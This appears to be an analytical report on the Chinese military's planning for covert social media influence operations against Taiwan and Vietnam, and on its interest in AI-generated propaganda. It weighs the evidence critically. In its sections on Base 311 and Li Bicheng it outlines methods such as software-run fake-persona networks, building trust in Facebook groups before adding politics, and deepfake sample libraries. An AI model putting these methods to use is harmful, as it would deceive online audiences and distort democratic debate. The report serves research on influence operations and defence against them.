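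In January 2016 the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects China's claim to Taiwan, won the presidency. Huayi staff then called for greater "awareness of online public opinion intervention". They suggested making cartoons and videos that would look less like propaganda, and having mainland scholars join Taiwanese online media and argue with users. Much of this advice could describe open propaganda, since a scholar who argues under his own name isn't deceiving anyone. The evidence for covert manipulation comes mainly from two later texts.

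In November 2017 a graduate student at the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute studied writing on PTT, a popular Taiwanese bulletin board whose users mix Mandarin with Southern Min, a language many Taiwanese speak. He warned that mainland phrasing would stand out and recommended that propaganda sound local. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun conclude that the goal of manipulating Taiwanese social media was "so pervasive across the PLA" that even a student could contribute. But their endnote suggests that he may simply have picked a subject he already knew, since he came from Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, and probably spoke Southern Min.

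Researchers and engineers from Base 311 and the National University of Defense Technology wrote the other text, the October 2018 article on equipment for CDO. They name Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan, as platforms that the PLA needed to explore further. They call for faster research on publishing in real time, imitating voices and following users' moods. They also suggest leasing or buying "local" media channels while "ensuring secrecy". Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun can't tell whether this means partners in China or in Taiwan.

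This article is the best evidence that Base 311 wanted to use CDO on foreign social media, but it is weaker evidence that the base was ready to do so. It reports "little research" on the necessary technology for the main platforms. The article was drafted in May 2018 and published in October, a month before Taiwan's local elections. Beauchamp-Mustafaga finds the timing notable because China was increasing its interference then. But engineers who were still asking for the tools in May were unlikely to have them working by November. The PLA could have run a simpler campaign without them, since fake accounts need no special equipment.

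### Taiwan's 2018 elections

The DPP did badly in the November 2018 elections. Han Kuo-yu of the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, which favours closer ties with China, unexpectedly became mayor of Kaohsiung, a large southern city. Officials from several agencies, including the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, blamed the Strategic Support Force for most of the disinformation during the campaign. They suggested that the force had around 300,000 personnel, but this is a poor measure of the effort against Taiwan because the force also handled space and cyber operations.

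Other Taiwanese leaders said less. President Tsai Ing-wen warned of fake news before the vote but was vague about its origins. After the defeat, her government and party talked about the party's own failings and avoided linking the results directly to disinformation. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun think they did so because Taiwan's politics were so partisan. In May 2019 a parliamentary committee published a report that dealt mostly with countermeasures. As of 2021, Taiwan had released nothing like the declassified American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election.

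In 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga noted that, besides the PLA, researchers had suggested the Party's Propaganda Department, its United Front Work Department and perhaps private contractors as possible culprits. Two years later, he and Drun cited a press report on Facebook groups that supported Han and were supposedly run from China. They thought the groups seemed to put the 2015 PLA article on Ko's campaign into practice. The resemblance doesn't prove much, because Facebook groups are an ordinary campaign tool.

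Beauchamp-Mustafaga has varied in how firmly he attributes interference to the PLA. In the introduction to his 2019 article he treated the PLA's interference as a fact, but later in the article he called Base 311 only "likely responsible". In 2021 he and Drun wrote that the PLA had clearly prepared for a covert campaign and "may have executed" one. In *Total War on Taipei* (2026), Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga are firmer again, writing that China has worked to turn its ideas into capabilities, "starting in 2018 with social media manipulation against Taiwan's election". They offer no new evidence for this, such as accounts traced to a PLA unit or a declassified finding.

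Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga also write that Base 311 researchers published "how-to guides for blending into Facebook groups" in 2018. Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 article describes such a guide. The closest match is the 2017 study, but its author was a student at a different institution and wrote about PTT. They may have another text in mind. Given the public evidence, "may have executed" is still the better description of what the PLA did in 2018.

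### The Vietnam thesis

PLA writers seldom name both a concept and the country they want to use it against. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith found an exception in a 2022 master's thesis from the Strategic Support Force's Information Engineering University. The student translated part of a 2020 Vietnamese book on military culture, edited by a Vietnamese senior colonel. She wrote that her work should help China "better conduct cognitive domain operations against Vietnam" and serve as a reference for external propaganda. She added that she disagreed with the book's statements about China.

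A book like this could help a propagandist understand what Vietnamese officers are proud of and what might offend them. However, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith report no proposed messages, audiences or timetable in the thesis. They call the thesis "direct evidence" of planning and consider it unusually authoritative because the university belonged to the same department as Base 311 and trained military linguists. That makes it plausible that someone would use the translation. But a student has reason to present her thesis as useful to the military, and her statement of purpose is not a plan by the unit that would run the operation.

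The supporting evidence is mixed. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith point out that Base 311 researchers wrote more about Vietnam in 2014, when China moved an oil rig into disputed waters. But two of the three articles they list appeared in January and April, before the rig arrived in May. A 2019 article from the base was about how Vietnamese news sites portrayed the Chinese city of Luoyang.

China Brief also cites a 2016 exercise at a PLA Navy college as evidence of planning for psychological warfare against Vietnam. In the exercise, China fought a country that was probably Vietnam, but it aimed its propaganda and psychological attacks at keeping the United States out. These attacks failed, and the American side sent two aircraft carrier groups.

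Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith refer to other organisations' research on China's efforts to shape what people in Vietnam read and hear, but they do not link the thesis to any observed operation. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga stated in 2026 that China had "more recently" worked on such capabilities against Vietnam, but they give no example, so the statement is hard to assess.

The 2024 article also argues that the PLA could conduct CDO almost anywhere, because students at the same university were translating texts from many languages. This is possible, but the article acknowledges that some of the translations served other purposes, such as military cooperation with Russia and Turkey. Its more useful point is that China may target authoritarian governments too, while the United States and European countries had offered help against disinformation almost entirely to other democracies.

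### A proposal for capturing a large city

*Military Art*, a PLA journal of military theory, published the most detailed plan in March 2025. The Central Military Commission oversees the journal, which circulates only within restricted military channels. The plan, which Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga analysed in July 2026, proposes "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare" to make a city surrender without occupying all of it or destroying its defenders. PLA writers had earlier used "incapacitation" for sonic and laser weapons that disable soldiers, but this plan applies the idea to a whole city and its residents.

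It has three lines of effort:

- **Blockade.** The PLA would stop supplies from reaching the city and attack aid on its way. It would bomb command centres and communication hubs, and use jamming and cyberattacks against military networks, news outlets and social media.
- **Precision strikes.** Drones and special forces would kill commanders and the operators of important equipment. Artillery and special forces would hit runways, electrical substations and sewage plants, but spare power plants and reservoirs, which would be hard to rebuild. Special forces would also seize useful facilities or bribe their way in.
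- **Cognitive attack.** Propaganda would present China's cause as just and accuse the city's leaders of wrongdoing. Soldiers and civilians would receive different messages, some of them hidden in videos and images on platforms such as TikTok.

The proposal never mentions Taipei. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga infer the target from its references to intervention by a "strong enemy", which usually means the United States, and to China's legal and emotional claims to the city. The inference is convincing because no other large city fits both descriptions as well. The Chinese phrase translated as "megacity" means "large city", so it can apply to Taipei, which has only about 2.5 million people.

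Mid-ranking and senior officers wrote the proposal. Lieutenant Colonel Li Hengrui and Senior Colonel Cheng Jinming work at the Academy of Military Science, where Cheng heads a research institute. Cheng also published a textbook on combined offensive operations in 2013. Lieutenant Colonel Wang Haiyuan teaches at a college of the People's Armed Police, the force that controls unrest inside China and might do the same in an occupied Taiwan. The officers' positions and the journal's standing make the proposal worth taking seriously, but it is not doctrine, as Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga note twice in China Brief. They suggest watching whether the PLA practises the idea in its exercises and keeps investing in the capabilities it needs.

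The proposal does not address a conflict between the blockade and the cognitive attack. The blockade is supposed to disrupt the city's social media, but the cognitive attack uses social media to persuade residents, who couldn't watch propaganda videos if their phones didn't work. The PLA might send its messages before the blockade or restore some services later, but it would have to choose when to cut off communications and when to use them for persuasion. Bombing might also strengthen residents' will to resist, as it often did in the Second World War.

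Civilian organisations would deliver much of the cognitive attack, under a national system that coordinates them with the military. This reflects "national total war", a Chinese strategy for preparing civilian institutions in peacetime to support a war. According to Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, China has yet to show that it can coordinate the whole country in this way. PLA analysts, however, believe the United States has already achieved such coordination in Ukraine. They interpret American officials' early prediction of a short war as a "cognitive smoke bomb" that led Russia to underestimate the Ukrainian army, though the officials may simply have been wrong.

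### Scale and effect in Taiwan

The Atlantic Council's *Chinese Messaging Across the Strait* (2020) found that coordinated social media operations had far less impact on Taiwan's 2020 presidential election than the Party had probably expected. It found little engagement with the material and attributed this partly to public awareness after 2018. Tsai won 57.1 per cent of the vote, against 38.6 per cent for Han, whom the Facebook groups had supported two years earlier.

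The volume has grown since then. Taipei Times (2025) and Taipei Times (2026) reported the National Security Bureau's yearly counts for 2024 and 2025, respectively. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) gives the most recent figure.

| Period | Items counted | Suspicious accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.329 million | 16,555 |
| 2024 | 2.159 million | 28,216 |
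| 2025 | 2.314 million | 45,590 |
| January to September 2026 | More than 2.5 million | Not reported |

These numbers cover only the items the bureau found, so they may rise because China posts more or because the bureau gets better at finding posts. The category is also broad. News reports variously describe the items as "controversial", "disputed or false" and disinformation, so some may be arguable opinions rather than lies. The totals also don't measure how many people saw or believed an item.

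The bureau attributes only some of this to the PLA. Its report on 2025 names the PLA's Cyberspace Force as one of several bodies that had Chinese technology companies build databases of online commentators and software for running fake accounts. Focus Taiwan's *China uses fake news sites, accounts to spread misinformation against Taiwan* (2026) also names the Party's Central Publicity Department, the Ministry of Public Security and several marketing firms. The clearest connection with military activity dates from April 2025. During PLA exercises around Taiwan, according to the bureau, Chinese hackers took over more than a dozen PTT accounts and spread false claims, including that China had blocked the island's natural gas shipments.

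A dispute in November 2026 showed that the number of accounts in a campaign can be a poor measure of its reach. Before local elections, Taiwan's government reported nearly 2,700 accounts on Threads, a social network owned by Meta, as part of a suspected Chinese campaign. One official said such accounts posed as ordinary Taiwanese, then attacked the government and announced that they would not vote. Meta removed the accounts but said none had posted about the election and most had no followers, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). The government also reported some 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos. The videos drew 2.35 million interactions, or about 1,100 each, so at least part of the suspected campaign reached an audience. China has long denied interfering in Taiwanese elections.

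The DPP, the main target, then had its best local elections since 2014. It won ten of the island's 22 cities and counties, up from five, and 48 per cent of the vote, though Shen lost in Taipei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan's Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026) attributes the results largely to local issues. The results make it less likely that the campaign had a large effect in China's favour, but they do not prove that it had none, because nobody knows how the DPP would have done without it.

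China's state media also use real statements by Taiwanese people, which a count of false items would miss. IORG, a research group in Taipei, identified 57 Taiwanese figures in 2,730 videos that Party media posted in the last quarter of 2025, Malay Mail reported in April 2026. Cheng Li-wun, the KMT's leader, appeared in 460 of them. By the November elections she was the most unpopular major politician in Taiwan, and many of her party's candidates kept their distance from her.

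The same report cites a long-running university survey that found no discernible shift in Taiwanese attitudes towards independence or unification since 2024. Only about 7 per cent wanted unification, either soon or eventually. But these attitudes may be the wrong measure of disinformation's effects. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) cites experts who say it can weaken trust in democracy even if it does not directly change how people vote.

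A phone survey by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies disinformation, found that supporters of the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party agreed more with rumours linked to China than DPP supporters did. So did people who got their information from influencers, online creators and fan pages. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), which describes the survey, acknowledges that these correlations do not establish a cause and that Doublethink Lab has ties to the DPP. People who already distrust the DPP may seek out channels that criticise it and believe rumours that make it look bad, many of which start in Taiwan. To distinguish this from Chinese influence, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they saw the material, and compare them with similar people who had not seen it.

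## Artificial intelligence in the PLA's influence work

PLA researchers took an interest in computer-generated propaganda long before the software was good enough. Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*, trace this interest to 2005, when PLA authors wrote about "synthetic information", fake content made partly from real material. In a 2011 paper by Bu and colleagues on manipulated video and three other papers, the RAND researchers found proposals for fake videos of an enemy leader giving troops false orders, "explosive political news" about such a leader, and subliminal messages. A 2020 article in a leading PLA journal noted that amateurs were already making deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) with free software.

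A single fake video might be enough to deliver a false order, but to make people believe their neighbours hold a certain opinion, a propagandist needs many accounts that behave like ordinary users for months. Li Bicheng, a Chinese military researcher, has been trying to automate such accounts since at least 2016.

### Li Bicheng's automated accounts

Li spent his career at PLA research institutions before he became a professor at Huaqiao University. He no longer claims a PLA affiliation, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga reported in his February 2024 testimony that Li still wrote with PLA researchers and received PLA funding. In 2016 Li called for better "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance". In June 2019 he and his co-authors, who included a researcher from Base 311, proposed a network of false personas controlled by software. They complained that existing posts were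 easy to identify and delete because they were mechanical and ignored differences in personality, occupation and age.

Their system would have five functions:

- receive orders and reports on public opinion from a command centre
- choose a suitable writing model and generate posts that fit a persona
- adjust the timing and approach as opinion changes
- publish the posts
- coordinate several personas

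In 2019 the second function was not feasible, because no available software could write convincingly in many different voices. Marcellino and colleagues think large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, now solve that problem and may also help with the last three functions. RAND's *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023) gives China's handling of COVID-19 as an example of an issue on which the personas could simulate agreement. The example must be RAND's own, since Li's paper appeared before the pandemic.

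RAND followed this with a study of Li's career by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, *Dr. Li Bicheng, or How China Learned to Stop Worrying* (2024). According to Yang (2024), in *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns*, the study drew on more than 220 of his Chinese-language articles. Smith and colleagues concluded that existing language models were good enough to run Li's system and that China could probably build it. They also described a simulated social network in which Chinese researchers want to test whether generated posts shift opinion as intended. The results would depend on assumptions about how people react to what they read, and nobody understands those reactions well.

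Li's publications suggest slower progress. In a January 2023 paper on adding emotion to generated text, he used a version of BERT, a Google model from an earlier generation than ChatGPT. In another article that year, he wrote that posting was still inefficient and relied on human labour. The Washington Times (2024) described Li as leading the Chinese military to adopt AI for networks of automated accounts. RAND's newsletter *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024) says only that he "may be" the military's leading expert. His papers, funding and co-authors show that people in the PLA take his idea seriously, but not that anyone has put the system into service.

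Base 311 had its own reasons to be interested in AI. Marcellino and colleagues cite a 2018 article by two of its researchers, Weng and Chen, that was probably meant as a guide to manipulating Facebook. It advised operators to join existing communities, chat about harmless subjects and bring in politics later. The article is probably one of the "how-to guides" that Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga mentioned in 2026, and it is better evidence of covert intent than the student's study of PTT. Automation would be especially useful for this method because it takes a lot of patience.

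### What generative AI changes

Before generative AI, a propagandist had to either pay people with the right language skills to write believable posts or use cheap, simple bots, which could post all day but repeated themselves. A language model can write thousands of different posts at little extra cost, and the variety makes them harder to detect.

Marcellino and colleagues argue that the biggest change is in "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message". Good phrasing by a machine does little to make a false claim more believable, but readers may trust an account that discusses football, answers questions and uses local slang, and then take its occasional political opinions seriously. Beauchamp-Mustafaga also distinguishes targeting from tailoring. Social media already let propagandists choose who would see a message, and generative AI lets them write a different message for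 each group or even each person.

The PLA has more to gain from AI than most, since its researchers often complain of a shortage of staff who know foreign languages and cultures. Marcellino and colleagues partly blame China's internet controls, which keep Chinese users away from foreign platforms. Some earlier campaigns against Taiwan were exposed by their use of the mainland's simplified characters. A model trained on Taiwanese posts would be unlikely to make that mistake.

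The RAND researchers also predicted that China might pay fewer Taiwanese influencers, since it could generate viral content itself. That seems doubtful, because influencers already have audiences that trust them, and fluent text does not create such an audience. Most of the Threads accounts that Meta removed before Taiwan's 2026 elections had no followers. Marcellino and colleagues acknowledge that the real-world effect of such campaigns is unclear, and cite research in which the campaigns failed to change strongly held opinions.

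### What PLA authors proposed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that PLA writers paid it little attention until March 2023. Their main idea was to run large networks of social bots. In April 2023, researchers at a state-owned company that supplies the PLA's command systems wrote that bots with personalities and political positions could hold long conversations and become "cognitive shaping tools". Two PLA writers had already called in 2022 for the "courage to use social bots" to drown out an enemy's social networks. Even fairly crude bots could do this, because it requires volume more than persuasion.

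Other proposals include a "precision cognitive attack", in which software would profile a person's preferences and write messages to suit them. It could also steer people into "information cocoons", where they hear mostly from others like themselves, which would deepen divisions in society. Some authors wanted to weaken support for an enemy's leaders, and one explained that AI could forge a politician's face, voice and emotions. The PLA calls this kind of attack on a leader's reputation "public opinion decapitation" and believes the United States used it against Iraq and Libya.

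The proposals come from fewer sources than their number suggests. Beauchamp-Mustafaga takes his material on information cocoons, personal profiles and slow influence through chatbots from a single article in the June 2023 issue of *Military Digest*. Two of its authors republished the text in another journal a month later. The lead author of the April article also reused his own text. Measuring the PLA's interest by counting articles would therefore count some of these ideas twice.

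Much of the PLA's writing on AI is about what the United States might do to China. PLA authors worried that ChatGPT, trained on Western material, would pass Western values to Chinese users without their noticing. A July 2023 article claimed that the US government was developing an "influence machine" that would combine generated content with personal targeting. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA author who proposed building a public chatbot with a hidden bias towards the Party, but he pointed out that Chinese censorship rules would produce something similar without any military plan.

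He warns against treating these fears as proof that the PLA's interest is purely defensive, because PLA authors often use American operations to justify Chinese ones. He also recommends an independent review of whether the US government's own information campaigns do more good than harm, since they may encourage China to respond in kind.

In 2021 one group of researchers, from the National University of Defense Technology and the Strategic Support Force, went beyond proposals and published a study of American politicians' Twitter posts. They trained several models on the posts of 21 prominent politicians, then used them to predict the views of 20 senators and governors, including how favourable each was to China. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the purpose was to find candidates whom China could support or oppose. The researchers wrote that they wanted to help intelligence analysts judge the future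 of US-China relations, which is also plausible, since a foreign ministry would want the same information for ordinary diplomacy.

PLA authors also admitted that the technology had weaknesses. Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, wrote in March 2023 that generative AI "should neither be underestimated nor overestimated", and mentioned problems with training data, trust and transparency. Another author pointed out that models struggle with puns and historical allusions and make things up. The April 2023 article put Chinese companies two to three years behind ChatGPT. That estimate is out of date. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes China as competitive with the United States in large language models. Concerns about using AI in the armed forces have persisted. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop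 and colleagues, 2026) found that many PLA decision-makers were beginning to recognise that using it would be difficult and might create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

### China Brief on Llama and DeepSeek

China Brief has published two articles on the PLA's use of particular language models, and influence is a minor subject in both. The first, Cheung (2024), *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, covers it in one short passage. Citing a single paper, Cheung reports that experts at the Academy of Military Science believe generative AI could produce media content to shape narratives and undermine an enemy's morale.

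The rest of the article covers other uses of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download and modify. Researchers at the Academy adapted it into ChatBIT, which answers military questions and helps analyse publicly available intelligence. They reported that ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another Llama-based model, on measures of translation and summarising. Engineers at an aircraft company used Llama 2 in a simulation of radar jamming and improved the jamming strategy's score by about 25 to 31 per cent. Others wanted to use Llama in combat simulations or police work. Meta's licence prohibits military use, but the company had no practical way to stop the PLA.

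Cheung's evidence consists of research papers. The second article, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), also draws on the PLA's procurement website. Over six months, Cheung and Lau found dozens of notices for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so this is a tiny share, although one supplier won contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi for AI hardware. The article discusses command systems, drones, electronic warfare and domestic policing, but does not mention influence operations abroad.

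The two articles therefore show that the PLA can obtain and adapt capable language models, but they give little evidence of whether it wants them for propaganda. Adapting a model to write posts would be easier than adapting one to jam a radar. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had similarly argued in his testimony that even the original ChatGPT would be more than adequate for the PLA's basic needs.

### Requests for deepfake tools

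Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found procurement evidence directly about influence. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". Users would be able to search the library, replace people's faces in videos and generate artificial scenes with sound.

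The ten languages suggest that the PLA had foreign audiences in mind. But engineers also need fake samples to train and test software that detects deepfakes, and in another request the PLA sought to buy four detection models and three sets of test data.

Some of the requests were for use inside China. One was for portable deepfake systems for Tibet, and another was for combining such systems with translating loudspeakers and drones that broadcast messages. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA could use these systems to manipulate opinion there. They included the domestic requests because the same tools could work abroad.

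Further requests resemble what PLA authors had proposed. The PLA asked for a system that would use a language model to collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse potential targets. It also wanted a platform to simulate how information spreads through online communities and how opinion changes, much like the simulated network in Li's research. Most likely, some PLA units wanted to try out the ideas in the journals.

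A request is better evidence of intent than an article because it shows that a unit was prepared to pay for something, but it does not show that a supplier delivered a working product or that anyone used it. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as signs of experiments and prototypes. They did not count requests by purpose, so their study cannot show how important influence was compared with other uses. Readers cannot easily check the researchers' interpretation because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual requests due to their sensitivity.

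### GoLaxy and the campaigns observed so far

Private and semi-private companies may supply some of these tools. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, shows that GoLaxy belongs to a large industry that earns most of its money inside China. Since 2016 the central government has made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to online criticism, so police forces, hospitals, courts and universities buy software that tracks what people say about them. Many of the same companies also sell systems for managing paid or volunteer commentators.

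The leaked documents show GoLaxy experimenting with AI that would write and spread comments, reposts and likes by itself, but researchers who examined the fake accounts in the files found them at an early stage and saw no sophisticated campaigns. Ohlberg concludes that fully automatic systems were mostly still being tested and that human operators did much of the work across the industry. GoLaxy also appears to have been short of money and to have struggled to create false personas on Facebook. Because Western platforms look for coordinated accounts, it had to make each persona behave more like a real user, which took more effort. Keeping a believable account open was still difficult even though generative AI had made the writing easier, and Marcellino and colleagues had expected accounts to become the new bottleneck.

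GoLaxy has publicly listed military and security bodies among its clients. TRS, a larger competitor, names the Ministry of State Security and several defence-related units as clients. Another company runs a joint data-processing centre with the National University of Defense Technology. Military and intelligence units rarely publish details of what they buy, so they may have bought software for monitoring public opinion rather than for posting. The accusation by Taiwan's National Security Bureau against the Cyberspace Force, however, concerns software for fake accounts.

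The campaigns that investigators have observed are even harder to connect with the PLA. Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified in February 2024 that there was "no direct evidence" that the PLA had adopted generative AI for influence operations. He listed three cases of use by Chinese actors more broadly:

- Microsoft reported in September 2023 that suspected Chinese accounts had been posting AI-generated images for about six months. The images drew more reactions from real users than earlier material had.
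- In December 2023 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described a network of YouTube channels that used AI-generated voices to praise China and criticise the United States. Yang gives its total as some 120 million views.
- In January 2024 Taiwanese officials accused the Ministry of State Security of making videos about President Tsai with artificial presenters. Few people seem to have watched them.

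The only case with a named agency points to the civilian intelligence service. The PLA may be better at hiding its work, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga suspects, or it may have started later. He noticed that researchers in the Strategic Support Force had published relatively little about generative AI, though they would probably have helped develop such a system.

The Washington Times wrote later that year that the PLA had already used ChatGPT through Spamouflage, a long-running network of pro-China accounts. But the passage it quotes from RAND's study of Li refers only to "Beijing", which could mean any part of the Chinese state. Ohlberg mentions a similar allegation by an executive at X that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform. She does not vouch for the number, and the allegation is about China as a whole rather than the PLA specifically.

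### Censorship and other priorities

A language model can produce text that the Party forbids. Chinese experts who asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from got the answer "China", which no Chinese official would want in a propaganda post. Even covert Chinese campaigns abroad usually stay close to what the Party says at home. Beauchamp-Mustafaga therefore thinks the PLA might avoid generative AI for fear of trouble with its superiors, or spend time on politically reliable models that perform worse.

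The PLA could have people check every post, but that would lose much of the labour saved. Censorship is probably less of an obstacle when the subject is a foreign government's failings. A post attacking Taiwan's ruling party over electricity prices need not mention China. The PLA could also use foreign models that anyone can download, although these might produce more forbidden answers.

Political controls could also affect how the PLA plans a campaign. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, warned that the PLA's intelligence analysis could become less objective if analysts relied on models built to conform to Party ideology. If a model's output left out the reasons many Taiwanese distrust the Party, it would be of little use to planners trying to change their minds.

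Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, analysed essays on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and 2024. He found that they discussed AI widely but focused mostly on battlefield awareness, support for commanders' decisions and unmanned weapons. The more ambitious ideas, such as intimidating an enemy's elite or directly manipulating its senior decision-makers, remained "largely theoretical". The essays may understate the PLA's interest in covert operations, since a newspaper is unlikely to publish plans for them. When the essays did discuss cognitive domain operations, they focused mainly on mass persuasion, which is closer to Li's network of false personas than to control of a commander's thoughts.
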